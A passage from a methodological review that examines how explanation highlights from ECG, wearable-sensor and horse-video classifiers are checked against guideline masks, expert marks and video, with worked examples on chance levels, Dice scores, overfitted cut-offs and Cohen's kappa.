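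Gumpfer and several co-authors have a conflict of interest because they proposed SIGN in an earlier paper, which they disclose. They ran every method through the same published code, and the gap between 63.8 and 4.6 percent is too large to be explained by small set-up choices that favoured SIGN. But the evidence comes from one network design and one collection of recordings.

### Why tall peaks attract attribution

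To measure how closely attribution tracked signal height, Gumpfer and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the absolute values of the signal and the attribution across time points. The average correlation over the four conditions was highest for Integrated Gradients, at 0.69. The three SIGN methods averaged between 0.03 and 0.16.

Much of the difference comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose the R peak is 1.5 millivolts high and the network's gradient there is 0.5, while the ST segment is depressed to −0.1 millivolts and the gradient there is −2. The network is four times as sensitive to the ST segment, yet gradient times input gives the R peak 0.75 and the ST segment only 0.2, because the ST segment is close to zero. Integrated Gradients has the same tendency when its baseline is flat at zero. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Signal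 or noise* that multiplying by the input shifts attribution towards prominent deflections.

SIGN replaces −0.1 with −1 and 1.5 with 1. The R peak then gets 0.5 and the ST segment gets 2, which restores the order of the sensitivities.

The plain gradient does not multiply by anything, so its poor result on ischaemia needs another explanation. In the example, its value at the ST segment is −2. The minus sign means raising the segment would lower the ischaemia score, so the depression supports the diagnosis. But the scoring keeps only positive attributions and discards this value. Gradient times SIGN turns it into +2, so the scoring keeps it. Since the two methods always give attributions of the same absolute size, the whole gap between −8.6 and 22.8 percent must come from the signs. A different rule for negative values could therefore have changed the plain gradient's place in the ranking.

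Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation with height is partly true by construction, since a product grows with each of its factors. They consider the failure on ischaemia better evidence of a bias. They suspect that subtracting a baseline does more harm than multiplying by the input, because gradient times input, which multiplies by the input but subtracts no baseline, stayed above chance on every condition.

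The results for atrioventricular block only partly support the paper's claim that methods that multiply by the input leave the PR interval almost without attribution. Integrated Gradients fits the claim, since it put 28.1 percent there, against 34.0 percent for random scores. But gradient times input put 56.9 percent there, and LRP without SIGN put 50.4 percent. These two methods may have marked the P wave, which lies in the PR interval and is small but not flat.

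Following the height of the signal may also not always be a mistake. In a linear model, an input of zero adds nothing to the output, so a method that gives no credit to a flat PR interval may be reporting its contribution correctly. A cardiologist, however, wants to know whether the interval lasts too long, which no single point on the flat line can show.

The tendency of attribution to fall on tall peaks matters most when a study reports agreement on the QRS complex alone. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* used Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's last layers. It found that 61.4 percent of the attribution for a classifier of irregular rhythms fell on the QRS complex, and describes this as "aligning with clinical expectations". In the study by Gumpfer and colleagues, the raw signal alone reached 60.7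 percent for right bundle branch block. The recordings differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a share of about 60 percent could come from the height of the QRS spike alone. The first study's perturbation test is better evidence. Deleting the top 20 percent of points lowered the classifier's confidence by 42.6 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for random attribution.

### Moving the edges of the masks

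Cardiologists can disagree by a few milliseconds about where an ST segment begins, so Gumpfer and colleagues widened and narrowed every mask by 10 and by 20 time steps at each edge (10 steps are 20 milliseconds at 60 beats per minute). They recalculated the random coverage each time and compared the worst scores again.

The ranking broadly held with shifts of 10 steps. The SIGN methods stayed above chance, and most of the methods that multiply by the input still failed on at least one condition. When the masks grew by 20 steps, several methods that had failed passed. The wider ST segment mask included part of the neighbouring QRS complex, so attribution on that tall spike counted as a hit. LRP with SIGN had the highest worst score at every setting.

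Small errors in the masks therefore do not change the main comparison. But widening the mask by 40 milliseconds at each edge turned a fail into a pass, with no change to the methods. A wide mask is especially risky when the region of interest lies next to the largest feature in the recording, because it raises the scores of methods biased toward that feature, which is the bias the test should detect.

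### What one model can account for

Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness to the network. On the same recordings and the same network, however, LRP put 63.8 percent of its attribution in the ST segment with SIGN and 4.6 percent without it. They argue that this difference must come from the methods, since the network did not change.

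Someone who used only LRP without SIGN might conclude that the network ignores the ST segment and has learned a shortcut, while someone who used only LRP with SIGN might conclude that it reasons like a cardiologist. Neither conclusion would be safe, because the choice of method alone can lead to either one.

Gumpfer and colleagues also argue that the ranking is informative because methods that disagree about one model cannot all describe it equally well. This argument is weaker, because the ranking measures closeness to the guideline, which indicates faithfulness only if the network uses the guideline region. If the network had learned to detect ischaemia from the shape of the QRS complex, the method with 4.6 percent could be the more faithful one. Two methods can also define "contribution" differently and both be correct by their own definitions, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example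 of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs.

The evidence that the networks use the guideline regions is their accuracy and an earlier study of the same design, which found that attribution fell mostly on the leads that guidelines recommend. But a network could be accurate by using a shortcut, and the earlier study relied on attribution methods, so it cannot show whether those methods are right. A network that detects ischaemia this well seems likely to make some use of the ST segment, since the diagnosis depends on it, but the study doesn't test this.

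The pooled scores cover only correct detections, so they also leave out false alarms. If a network sometimes reports ischaemia because of a noisy electrode, the clearest examples would be among those false alarms.

### When the model uses something else

Menadjiev and colleagues scored whole regions of the beat instead of single time points, using boundaries that cardiologists had marked. Premature beats that start in the lower chambers have an abnormal QRS complex. The QRS complex ranked first on 31 of 40 of these beats, as clinically expected.

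Menadjiev and colleagues then examined a classifier for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber that cardiologists recognise chiefly from the height of the QRS complex. This classifier received the patient's age and sex as well as the trace. When the analysis scored only the trace, the QRS complex ranked first in 57.5 percent of 40 cases. When it also scored age and sex, the QRS complex ranked first in 32.5 percent and age in 62.5 percent. As a separate check, they replaced each patient's age with the typical age in the data, changing nothing else. The classifier's output changed by about as much as expected from the attribution.

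This classifier relies on age, which has no position in time. If its highlights were scored against a mask over the QRS complex, they would lose points for missing the expected region. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a fixed anatomical reference is meaningful only to the extent that the model uses that region.

A highlight can also land in the expected region when the model has failed at its task. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, studied the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A long QT interval can precede a dangerous rhythm. They trained one network on plain images of single heartbeats and another on images with the area under the QT interval coloured according to risk. They tested both on people with epilepsy from UK Biobank, a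 large British health study.

The plain-image network flagged only 23 of 125 at-risk beats at the first visit, but its highlights seemed to be in the right place. GradientShap, another method related to SHAP, scored 0.867 for agreement with a mask over the QT region and −0.048 on a perturbation test. Occlusion scored 0.746 and −0.630 on the same two measures.

The missed beats explain part of the poor perturbation result. When the network already predicts low risk for a beat, changing the highlighted area cannot lower that prediction much. For one of the gradient methods, the colour network shows the same pattern, with a median of 0.698 on the beats it flagged and −0.092 on those it missed. The high agreement is harder to defend. The mask only approximates the QT region, and in the two example beats that Hutchinson and colleagues print, the QT interval takes up about 40 percent of the time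 from one beat to the next. With a target that large, an agreement score is hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison. The network also missed most of these beats, so the agreement cannot show that it detected the danger.

### Marks on individual recordings

Guideline masks take little expert time, because two cardiologists can set them once for thousands of beats, but they can't reflect what is unusual about one patient. Experts can instead mark each recording, as they did for 20 recordings in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026).

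CineECG converts the 12 ECG leads into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. Dobiczek and colleagues wanted to know whether highlights on this path agree better with experts than highlights on the ordinary trace. They trained one classifier on each kind of signal to separate normal from abnormal recordings, using 400 milliseconds from each of 8,000 PTB-XL examples. The classifier for the ordinary trace was right 83 percent of the time, and the one for CineECG was right 79 percent of the time.

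Two experts then marked the parts that mattered for their diagnosis in 20 other recordings, half of them normal. The experts saw neither the original labels nor the classifiers' predictions, which meets the blinding condition. They marked windows of at least 25 milliseconds in the first 150 milliseconds and at least 50 milliseconds after that. If an expert named a single instant, the researchers extended it by 10 milliseconds on each side.

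The study measures overlap with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{overlap}}{\text{length of highlight} + \text{length of expert marks}}$$

In the tremor example, a 6-second highlight that overlaps a 6-second event by 2 seconds has a Dice score of 4/12, or 0.33. Highlights on the ordinary trace scored 0.47. When Dobiczek and colleagues summed the same attribution over the 12 leads and placed it on the CineECG path, the score rose to 0.56. Attribution from the classifier trained directly on CineECG scored 0.49.

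These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers turned attribution scores into highlights. They tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest Dice score. They chose the attribution method and the treatment of negative scores in the same way. For the ordinary trace, four methods, three treatments and 101 cut-offs make 1,212 settings, and the researchers used the same 20 recordings to pick the best setting and to report its score. The best of so many settings will look good partly by luck. The confidence intervals, 0.44 to 0.52 and 0.51 to 0.62, don't account for this because the researchers calculated them after choosing the settings. Choosing the settings on 19 recordings and scoring the twentieth, then repeating this for each recording, would have given a fairer figure from the same data.

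The paper also gives no chance level, which can be high for the Dice score. A cut-off of zero can highlight the entire recording. If the experts marked a share $p$ of the time, highlighting everything scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.47 when 31 percent of the time is marked and 0.56 when 39 percent is. Dobiczek and colleagues recognise that a cut-off near zero signals a failure to single anything out. Their results suggest that the chance level is not far below the reported scores. On the CineECG path, one method whose scores had practically no rank correlation with the experts' marks still reached a Dice score of 0.46.

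The scores of 0.47 and 0.56 are also hard to compare because the experts marked the ordinary trace and the CineECG path separately, so each score uses a different reference. The improvement may come from averaging over the leads, which removes noise, or from marks on the path that are easier to match. The paper doesn't report how closely the two experts agreed, which would help show what score is realistic.

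Fixing the size of the highlight in advance avoids the need to tune a cut-off. *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025) asked two cardiologists to independently choose the 20 most relevant patches in each of 20 recordings, half of which showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. It compared their choices with the 20 patches that had the highest attention scores and described the two as broadly consistent. Because the highlight is limited to 20 patches, it can't increase its agreement with the cardiologists by covering the whole recording. The share of patches expected to match by chance is 20 divided by the number of patches in the recording.

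Dobiczek and colleagues found that highlights on the CineECG path agreed better with the experts when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they matched (0.50), which they call a paradox. They suggest that the attribution highlights the diseased part of the beat even when the classifier gives the wrong label, which would make it useful for finding errors. With only 20 recordings, the difference may be noise, and it nearly disappears on the ordinary trace (0.48 and 0.47).

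Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show what misled the model. If the highlights really do match the experts equally well whether the classifier is right or wrong, they may reflect the shape of the trace rather than how the classifier used it. One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. In a recording that the classifier labelled correctly, the attribution dipped where the trace crossed zero and stayed low over much of the T wave, even where the expert had marked it. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the dips to vanishing gradients, but they used Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. With a baseline near zero, this would produce the same dips however large the gradients were.

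## Human activity and horse pain compared with behaviour seen on video

The experts who marked heart recordings saw the same traces as the classifier. When a classifier uses movement sensors, a video camera can provide a reference that the classifier never receives. Two early studies, from 2019 and 2021, compared classifiers' highlights with behaviour on video. One classifier received sensor data and the other received the video itself, and both learned only from labels for whole recordings.

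### Finding an activity in 41 seconds of movement

Wang, He and Zhang (2019), in *Attention-based Convolutional Neural Network for Weakly Labeled Human Activities Recognition*, had seven people carry an iPhone in their right trouser pocket. The phone recorded acceleration in three directions, 50 times a second. Each sequence lasts 41 seconds and contains walking plus one of four other activities: jogging, jumping, going upstairs or going downstairs. The label gives the other activity but not when it happened.

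Their network computes a list of numbers $l_i$ for each position $i$ in the sequence and another list $G$ for the sequence as a whole. A compatibility score $c_i$ measures how well the two fit together, and sets the attention weight $a_i$:

$$c_i = u^\top (l_i + G), \qquad a_i = \tanh(c_i), \qquad g = \sum_i a_i l_i$$

The network learns the list $u$ in training and computes the label from the weighted sum $g$. It does this at three of its layers. With $\tanh$, the network reached 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for the same network without attention. When Wang and colleagues instead forced the weights to add up to 1, nearly all the weight went to a few positions, and accuracy was about 85 percent.

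The researchers locate the activity by adding up the compatibility scores in a sliding window around each position and centring a highlight on each local peak of these sums. Suppose the scores are 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The highest single score is at the third position, but the sum of three neighbouring scores is highest around the seventh, at 4. The method therefore favours a sustained response over an isolated spike. The width is fixed at 128 steps, or 2.56 seconds at the full sampling rate, so the length of a highlight doesn't indicate how long the activity lasted.

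Wang and colleagues found the true positions by matching video to the sensor data by hand. The only evidence they give about location is an example in which the highlights based on the sums fell inside the activity, while one based on the raw scores crossed its edge. They measured accuracy on about 15,000 test sequences but don't report how often a highlight landed in the right place.

An example is weak evidence because a randomly placed highlight could also fall within the activity. If the activity fills half of a 40.96-second sequence, the probability that a random 2.56-second window lies entirely inside it is (20.48 − 2.56) / (40.96 − 2.56), or 47 percent.

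The accuracy may also be too high. The dataset has 76,157 sequences, which would be 867 hours of recording if none overlapped. That is implausible for seven people with a phone, so the sequences probably overlap heavily. If overlapping sequences ended up in both the training and the test data, the network was tested partly on data it was trained on.

### High accuracy with poor location

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Sequential Weakly Labeled Multi-Activity Localization and Recognition on Wearable Sensors* (Wang, He and Zhang, 2020), shows that a classifier can be accurate even when its highlights are poorly placed. Ten people with a phone on the wrist did three kinds of arm stretch, for about five seconds each. The labels gave the order of the stretches in each sequence but not their times. When every training sequence contained two stretches, accuracy was 99.0 percent, but the attention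 weights did not track the stretches well. Adding sequences with a single stretch made the highlights clearer, although accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the network could not learn what a single stretch looks like from pairs alone. They again show location only in example plots. For one dataset, they also set the width of the highlight by how long the marked activities lasted on average, so the reference influenced the highlights before the comparison.

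*WS-IMUBench* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well methods locate activities in time. It uses seven sets of wearable-sensor recordings to test seven methods that learn from whole-sequence labels, and compares these with three methods that learn from marked start and end times. A predicted segment counts as correct if it names the right activity and its intersection over union with a marked segment reaches a threshold. The score, from 0 to 100, averages precision over all activities and over thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The table gives the best score for each kind of method.

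| Dataset | Median length of an activity (seconds) | Sensor channels | Whole-sequence labels | Marked times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang-Time | 1.8 | 3 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Opportunity | 2.6 | 113 | 10.7 | 50.8 |
| XRFV2 | 7.0 | 36 | 26.8 | 84.3 |
| WetLab | 11.2 | 3 | 16.3 | 37.1 |
| SBHAR | 12.8 | 3 | 37.2 | 94.7 |
| WEAR | 43.1 | 12 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| RWHAR | 621.2 | 21 | 65.1 | 70.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that short activities and few sensor channels make it harder to locate an activity in time. Long activities do have the best scores, but the rest of the pattern is less clear. Hang-Time has the shortest activities and only three channels, yet training with whole-sequence labels worked almost as well there as training with marked times. The same method's scores can also vary greatly between datasets. One method that uses attention weights scored 65.1 on RWHAR and 1.1 on SBHAR.

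Highlights can also be mostly right and still miss much of the activity. On WEAR, a method called CDur had 75 percent precision per time step but 47 percent recall, and its overall score was only 15.7. A few plots of its highlights might look convincing, since most of the highlighted time would fall on the right activity. Li and colleagues describe missing much of an activity as a common weakness of training on whole-recording labels, because a model can get the label right from the most distinctive part alone.

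### Learning horse pain from labels for whole videos

A person watching a video can see stair climbing directly, but a veterinarian can see only behaviour that often accompanies pain. In *Equine Pain Behavior Classification via Self-Supervised Disentangled Pose Representation*, Rashid, Broomé and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on video from an experiment that caused temporary joint pain in a hind leg in eight horses. *Identification of Body Behaviors and Facial Expressions Associated with Induced Orthopedic Pain* (Ask, Rhodin and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment.

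Four surveillance cameras filmed each horse in its stall. Rashid and colleagues used only footage without people nearby, because horses may hide pain from humans. They labelled two hours from before the injection "no pain" and the two hours closest to the highest veterinary pain score "pain". They then cut the footage into 3,310 "pain" and 3,183 "no pain" segments of up to two minutes, without checking individual segments for signs of pain.

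With only eight horses, a classifier could easily learn irrelevant details such as lighting or coat colour. To prevent this, Rashid and colleagues first trained a network to redraw a frame from one camera as seen from another. The network splits the frame into separate descriptions of the horse's pose and appearance. The researchers supplied the background separately and took the appearance from a different moment, so the pose description had to contain the horse's current posture. The pain classifier receives only this pose description, which has 600 numbers per frame.

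The classifier gives each frame a probability of pain and averages the highest ones, a form of multiple-instance learning:

$$y^P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in S} y^P_t$$

Here $y^P_t$ is the probability for frame $t$, and $S$ contains the $k$ frames with the highest probabilities. In testing, $k$ is one eighth of the frames, or 15 of the 120 frames in a two-minute segment. Because a horse in pain doesn't show it constantly, this design allows most frames of a pain segment to have low probabilities, but a segment without pain should have no frames with high ones.

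Rashid and colleagues compared this with training that gives every frame, or every five-second clip, the label of its segment. They always tested on a horse that was not in the training data. Each F1 score is the average of the scores for pain and no pain.

| Training | F1 score (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring frames | 58.5 | 60.9 |
| Every frame separately | 49.1 | 55.2 |
| Highest-scoring clips | 55.9 | 57.8 |
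| Every clip separately | 52.2 | 57.0 |

The paper describes the F1 score of 49.1 percent as lower than random and infers that pain behaviour is not present in every frame. The inference is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. The F1 score is below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, but the accuracy of 55.2 percent is above it. The F1 score also has a standard deviation of 10.9 points across the horses, so 49.1 percent is not clearly different from 50. For five-second clips, the accuracy of the two training methods differs by only 0.8 points. A more common form of multiple-instance learning did no better than training on every frame, with an F1 score of 47.7 percent. The advantage of multiple-instance learning therefore seems to depend on the particular way of averaging used.

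### Pain signs in the highest-scoring clips

Rashid and colleagues then looked at clips that the classifier had correctly labelled as painful. The behaviours in these clips included lowered ears, a lowered head, lifting a hind limb to keep weight off it, looking at the flank, lying down, stretching and frequent tail flicking. All of these appear in the scales that veterinarians use to assess pain. Rashid and colleagues had expected the classifier to detect only body behaviour, and they conclude that it had also learned ear movements.

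These examples show that pain signs occur in some highlighted clips, but not that the classifier used them. A clip with lowered ears also shows the rest of the horse. If horses in pain tend to lower both their heads and their ears, a classifier that uses only head position will select many clips with lowered ears.

In *Sharing Pain*, a study with several of the same authors, Broomé, Ask and colleagues (2021) interpret the pose classifier differently. They write that a classifier given only the pose cannot take facial expressions into account, and suggest that it may have recognised a posture the horse adopted because of earlier pain. The two papers can't both be right about the ears. One way to find out is to test whether ear position can be predicted from the 600 pose numbers. If it can't, the classifier cannot have used ear position.

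The classifier is wrong about 39 percent of the time, so many of its correct answers could be lucky guesses. Choosing only correct answers therefore doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it recognises 22 percent of segments and guesses the rest by coin toss. It would be right 61 percent of the time, but almost two thirds of those correct answers would be due to luck. The highlights in those segments would have little to do with pain, even if some happened to show a lowered ear.

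In the horse study, the classifier takes as input the same footage that the observer watches, unlike in the sensor study. A sudden movement could therefore both raise the classifier's score and draw the observer's attention. Rashid and colleagues do not say that anyone judged the clips without knowing the classifier's output.

### The clips that nobody highlighted

Rashid and colleagues show no low-scoring clips and do not count how many clips contained each sign. Without these, it is impossible to tell whether the highlighted clips are special. Suppose an observer inspects the 20 highest-scoring clips out of 100 and finds a pain sign in 16 of them. The meaning of this depends on the other 80 clips:

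| | Highlighted clips with a sign | Other clips with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Useful highlights | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Uninformative highlights | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

An observer who looks only at the highlighted clips sees the same thing in both cases. But in the first case a highlighted clip is eight times as likely to show a sign, while in the second the observer would have found just as many signs in 20 clips chosen at random.

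The second case is realistic when the list of signs is long. If an observer accepts any of ten signs, and each one independently appears in 15 percent of clips whether or not the horse is in pain, then about 80 percent of all clips will contain at least one. Healthy horses also turn their ears back and lie down. Broomé and colleagues stress that all of these behaviours also occur without pain, and that their frequency and combinations indicate pain.

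Their own study has the missing information, though for a different classifier. This one used ordinary video that showed the horse's face. They selected 25 five-second clips, 13 of them from horses in pain, and listed the signs in every clip, whatever the classifier's answer. Counting the signs in their list gives the following:

| Sign | Classified as pain (13 clips) | Classified as no pain (12 clips) |
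|---|---|---|
| At least one facial sign of pain | 11 | 9 |
| Ears turned back | 8 | 6 |
| Lowered head | 6 | 0 |

Facial signs of pain appeared in 85 percent of the highlighted clips, but also in 75 percent of the others, so the first figure alone could mislead. Broomé and colleagues note that the ears were turned back in all three of the most confident correct detections of pain. Over all 25 clips, the difference was small, with ears turned back in 62 percent of the highlighted clips and 50 percent of the others. The three examples alone would therefore overstate the evidence that the classifier used the ears.

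The lowered head separates the two groups much better. It also matches the classifier's predictions better than it matches the actual labels, since it appeared in 4 of the 13 clips with pain and 2 of the 12 without. This suggests that the classifier relied on head height, or on something that goes with it, and sometimes made errors as a result. The conclusion is tentative because there were only 25 clips and several signs to choose from, but it could not have been drawn from the highlighted clips alone.

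Veterinary research already compares how often the signs occur with and without pain. Rashid, Silventoinen and colleagues (2020) did this for facial movements in *Equine Facial Action Coding System for determination of pain-related facial responses*. Automatic detectors may eventually make such counts less laborious. *Read My Ears! Horse Ear Movement Detection for Equine Affective State Assessment* (2025) trains models to recognise ear movements directly. If these models are accurate enough, they could count ear movements in every clip, highlighted or not.

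Until then, people have to do the counting, and a study of infant movement offers a good model. In *Infant movement classification through pressure distribution analysis* (2022), two assessors independently judged 2,800 randomly chosen five-second video clips from two age periods. They saw the clips in random order and did not know the infants' ages. For the horses, researchers could mix high-scoring and low-scoring clips in the same way and hide the scores. Taking both kinds from the same segments would keep the horse and the time of day the same, since a horse may lie down simply because it is night. Including high-scoring clips from segments without pain would also show what causes false alarms. Ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring clips per horse would come to about 13 minutes of film.

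## Tremor in daily life and the difficulty of checking by hand

The walker and horse data came with at least some video to check, but most wearable data come from daily life, where nobody is filming. The phone-call data of Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, include no record of when anyone's hand shook.

### Tremor during phone calls

Forty-five people, 31 with Parkinson's disease and 14 without, installed an app that recorded the phone's acceleration for up to the first 75 seconds of every call. Each person contributed 121 recordings on average. The researchers cut off the first and last five seconds, when people pick up or hang up, and divided the rest into five-second segments. They discarded segments with little movement and kept up to 1,500 of the remaining segments per person, choosing those with the most energy in the tremor band. The network then combined the segments using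 attention weights.

This selection itself makes tremor-like highlights more likely, but it removed no segments for most people. People had 535 segments on average, so at most about a third of people can have reached the limit of 1,500. The selection matters more in the runs where the researchers lowered the limit to 100.

The labels have a larger effect. Neurologists had scored everyone's tremor, but tremor comes and goes, and an examination can fall in a quiet period. A patient may also shake in one hand and hold the phone in the other. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on labels from two signal-processing experts. The experts studied the recordings of people with extreme clinical scores to learn what tremor looks like in an acceleration trace. They then inspected the other people's recordings, taking clinical scores and self-reports into account, and labelled a person as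 having tremor if they saw an episode in at least one call. A classifier trained this way learns to find oscillations that an expert can see in the trace, so we should expect its highlights to look like tremor.

The table shows how well the classifier did on people left out of its training, judged against each kind of label. Sensitivity is the share of people with tremor whom it detected, and specificity is the share of people without tremor whom it classified as tremor-free.

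| Source of the label | People with tremor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal experts | 16 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Neurologist, hand at rest | 17 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neurologist, hand raised or moving | 13 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Patient's own report | 24 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The F1 scores here are recalculated from precision and sensitivity. The paper reports 0.943 for the signal experts and 0.711 for tremor at rest, but its figures match an average of sensitivity and specificity instead.

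Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap between the experts and the neurologists to errors in the clinical labels, which is probably part of the explanation. Tremor at rest also fades during purposeful movement and can return when a person holds a posture, according to *Wavelet-Based Tremor Quantification From Wrist-Worn Sensor Data*, so a score for a resting hand may not describe a hand holding a phone. But the scores for a raised or moving hand agreed no better with the classifier. The simpler explanation is that the signal experts examined the same traces that were given to the classifier, and the classifier was trained on their labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the classifier would send few people to a doctor needlessly because its specificity exceeds 99 percent, but judged by the neurologists' scores for tremor at rest, it would wrongly flag about 4 of the 28 people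 without tremor.

### Four segments from one person

The only direct evidence about the highlights is a plot of four segments from one person with tremor. The two segments with the highest weights show a regular oscillation at about 7 cycles per second, and the two with the lowest weights do not. Including low-weighted segments is an improvement on the horse study, which showed only highlighted clips. But four segments are less than 1 percent of the average participant's data, and there is no independent evidence of when this person's hand shook.

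When the researchers gave every segment its person's label and averaged the predictions, a similar network detected only 48 percent of the people with tremor, compared with 87 percent when it used attention weights. This suggests that tremor occurs in only some segments and that weighting them helps. It doesn't show that the weights fall on the segments with tremor, because the arm-stretch classifier described earlier was 99 percent accurate even though its attention weights were poorly placed.

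### Later work on tremor

Papadopoulos and Delopoulos (2023), in *Leveraging unlabelled data in multiple-instance learning problems*, added phone calls from 454 people with no tremor label. They search for the small change to a person's segments that would most alter the classifier's output, and train the classifier to give nearly the same output despite that change. This method needs no labels, and it raised the F1 score for the 45 labelled people by up to 9 percent. It did not provide the times when tremor occurred, and they write that there is still no easy way to get them.

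In *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025) used video to mark when tremor occurred. They filmed 24 people with Parkinson's disease and 24 without it at home while a wrist sensor recorded rotation. Only eight of the patients had tremor. The researchers trained a detector on the video marks, so it is not a whole-recording classifier, but their results show what a video reference for tremor would be like. The detector found 61 percent of the tremor, with a specificity of 97 percent. Activities that triggered false alarms included brushing teeth, washing dishes, stirring tea and typing.

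In some windows, the sensor recorded an oscillation of 3 to 5 cycles per second while the video showed no rhythmic movement. Specificity was also lower in patients with tremor (91 percent) than in people without Parkinson's disease (99 percent). Timmermans and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms were real tremor too subtle to see on video. Checking against the video would wrongly count a highlight on such a tremor as an error.

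The sensor traces were also sometimes unclear. The researchers inspected 7,160 windows from another group of 179 patients, who had worn a different device without a camera, and marked 12 percent of the windows as doubtful. The detector's estimated sensitivity in this group was 37 percent or 58 percent, depending on whether doubtful windows counted as tremor.

Errors in single windows can cancel out over a week. The share of time with tremor was almost the same in two consecutive weeks, with a reliability of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* describes a similar use of the Apple Watch, which detected changes in tremor over a year in people with early Parkinson's disease. These results are useful for doctors, but they do not show that a particular five-second highlight is correct.

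### What marking costs

Even when video exists, checking it by hand is slow. Wang, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised decoding of long-term, naturalistic human neural recordings*, used video of six epilepsy patients whom a hospital filmed around the clock. Two students marked movement, speech, rest and other behaviour in randomly chosen two-minute stretches, and each minute of video took them about five minutes. They covered at least 40 minutes per patient per day, or about 3 percent of the footage. Over four days for each patient, that is at least 16 hours of video and about 80 hours of work. Marking one patient's full day would take about 120 hours.

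Finer marks take much longer to make. For *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) needed about 40 hours of expert work to mark 200 clips of mice, each 200 frames long. At 30 frames per second, that is about 22 minutes of footage, so each minute took about 108 minutes to mark. The experts assigned every frame one of six behaviours, some of which blend into each other, such as turning and walking.

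Video and sensor recordings also need a common clock. In *EweAcT* (Riaboff, Andriamampandry and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sheep behaviour, the clocks in the collar sensors drifted by several seconds over four to eight hours. To correct the drift, the researchers spun the sensors in a motorised cylinder before and after each session, which left a recognisable pattern at a known time. Two observers then spent several months marking the behaviour in the videos, which gave 71 hours of labelled sensor data.

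Checking highlights takes much less marking than training a detector. The phone calls in the tremor study total roughly 50 hours, which would take about 250 hours to mark at the hospital rate. Ten highly weighted segments and ten randomly chosen ones per person would be only 75 minutes of video, or about six hours of work. The main obstacle for the phone calls is therefore that no camera recorded them.

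### Cohen's kappa

The two students in the hospital study agreed on 92.0 percent of what they both marked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. An observed agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.82 give a $p_e$ of about 0.56, so the students would have agreed a little more than half the time by chance.

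The same 92 percent can mean much less when the event is rare. Imagine two neurologists who each mark tremor in 8 of 100 windows:

| | Second neurologist: tremor | Second neurologist: no tremor |
|---|---|---|
| First neurologist: tremor | 4 | 4 |
| First neurologist: no tremor | 4 | 88 |

The neurologists agree on 4 + 88 = 92 windows. By chance, both would mark tremor with probability 0.08 × 0.08 and both would mark no tremor with probability 0.92 × 0.92, so $p_e$ is about 0.853. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. Most of the agreement comes from windows that neither marked as tremor, and both marked only 4 of the 12 windows that at least one of them did. Highlights that matched one neurologist's marks perfectly would have a precision of only 50 percent against the other's.

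A high kappa can also come from behaviour that is easy to label. The two sheep observers reached a kappa above 0.80 on one hour of video from two animals, after training in which they could discuss the definitions. They compared their marks every half second, but grazing and resting can last for minutes, so a two-second disagreement about when grazing began would barely lower the score. The same disagreement would cover a third of a six-second tremor. The observers also left stretches unmarked when the behaviour was hard to identify, so the dataset omits many of the cases on which people would disagree.

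### Errors that people make

Kappa measures whether two people agree, but both can be wrong in the same way. *Track Xplorer* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) describes several errors that a team found when it compared classifiers with technicians' video marks. The team had recorded 25 people with Parkinson's disease performing a fixed series of tasks while wearing six sensors.

Some "walking" marks began before the patient's feet moved. The technician knew which task came next and probably marked the patient's intention to walk. Two technicians who knew the protocol could both make this mistake and still have a high kappa.

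Other errors came from mismatched definitions. The technician counted walking only after at least three steps in one direction, while the classifier had learned to detect any horizontal movement of the feet. When a patient took two steps to reach an object, the classifier's detection counted as a false alarm. The team had similar trouble defining turns and debated whether rotating the chest without moving the legs should count.

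The technician's marks also had gaps. The walking classifier had more false alarms than expected, and the video showed that patients had walked out of the camera's view, where the technician could not see them walking. The team asked the technician to mark all off-camera periods and then excluded those periods, which is better than treating a missing mark as evidence that nothing happened.

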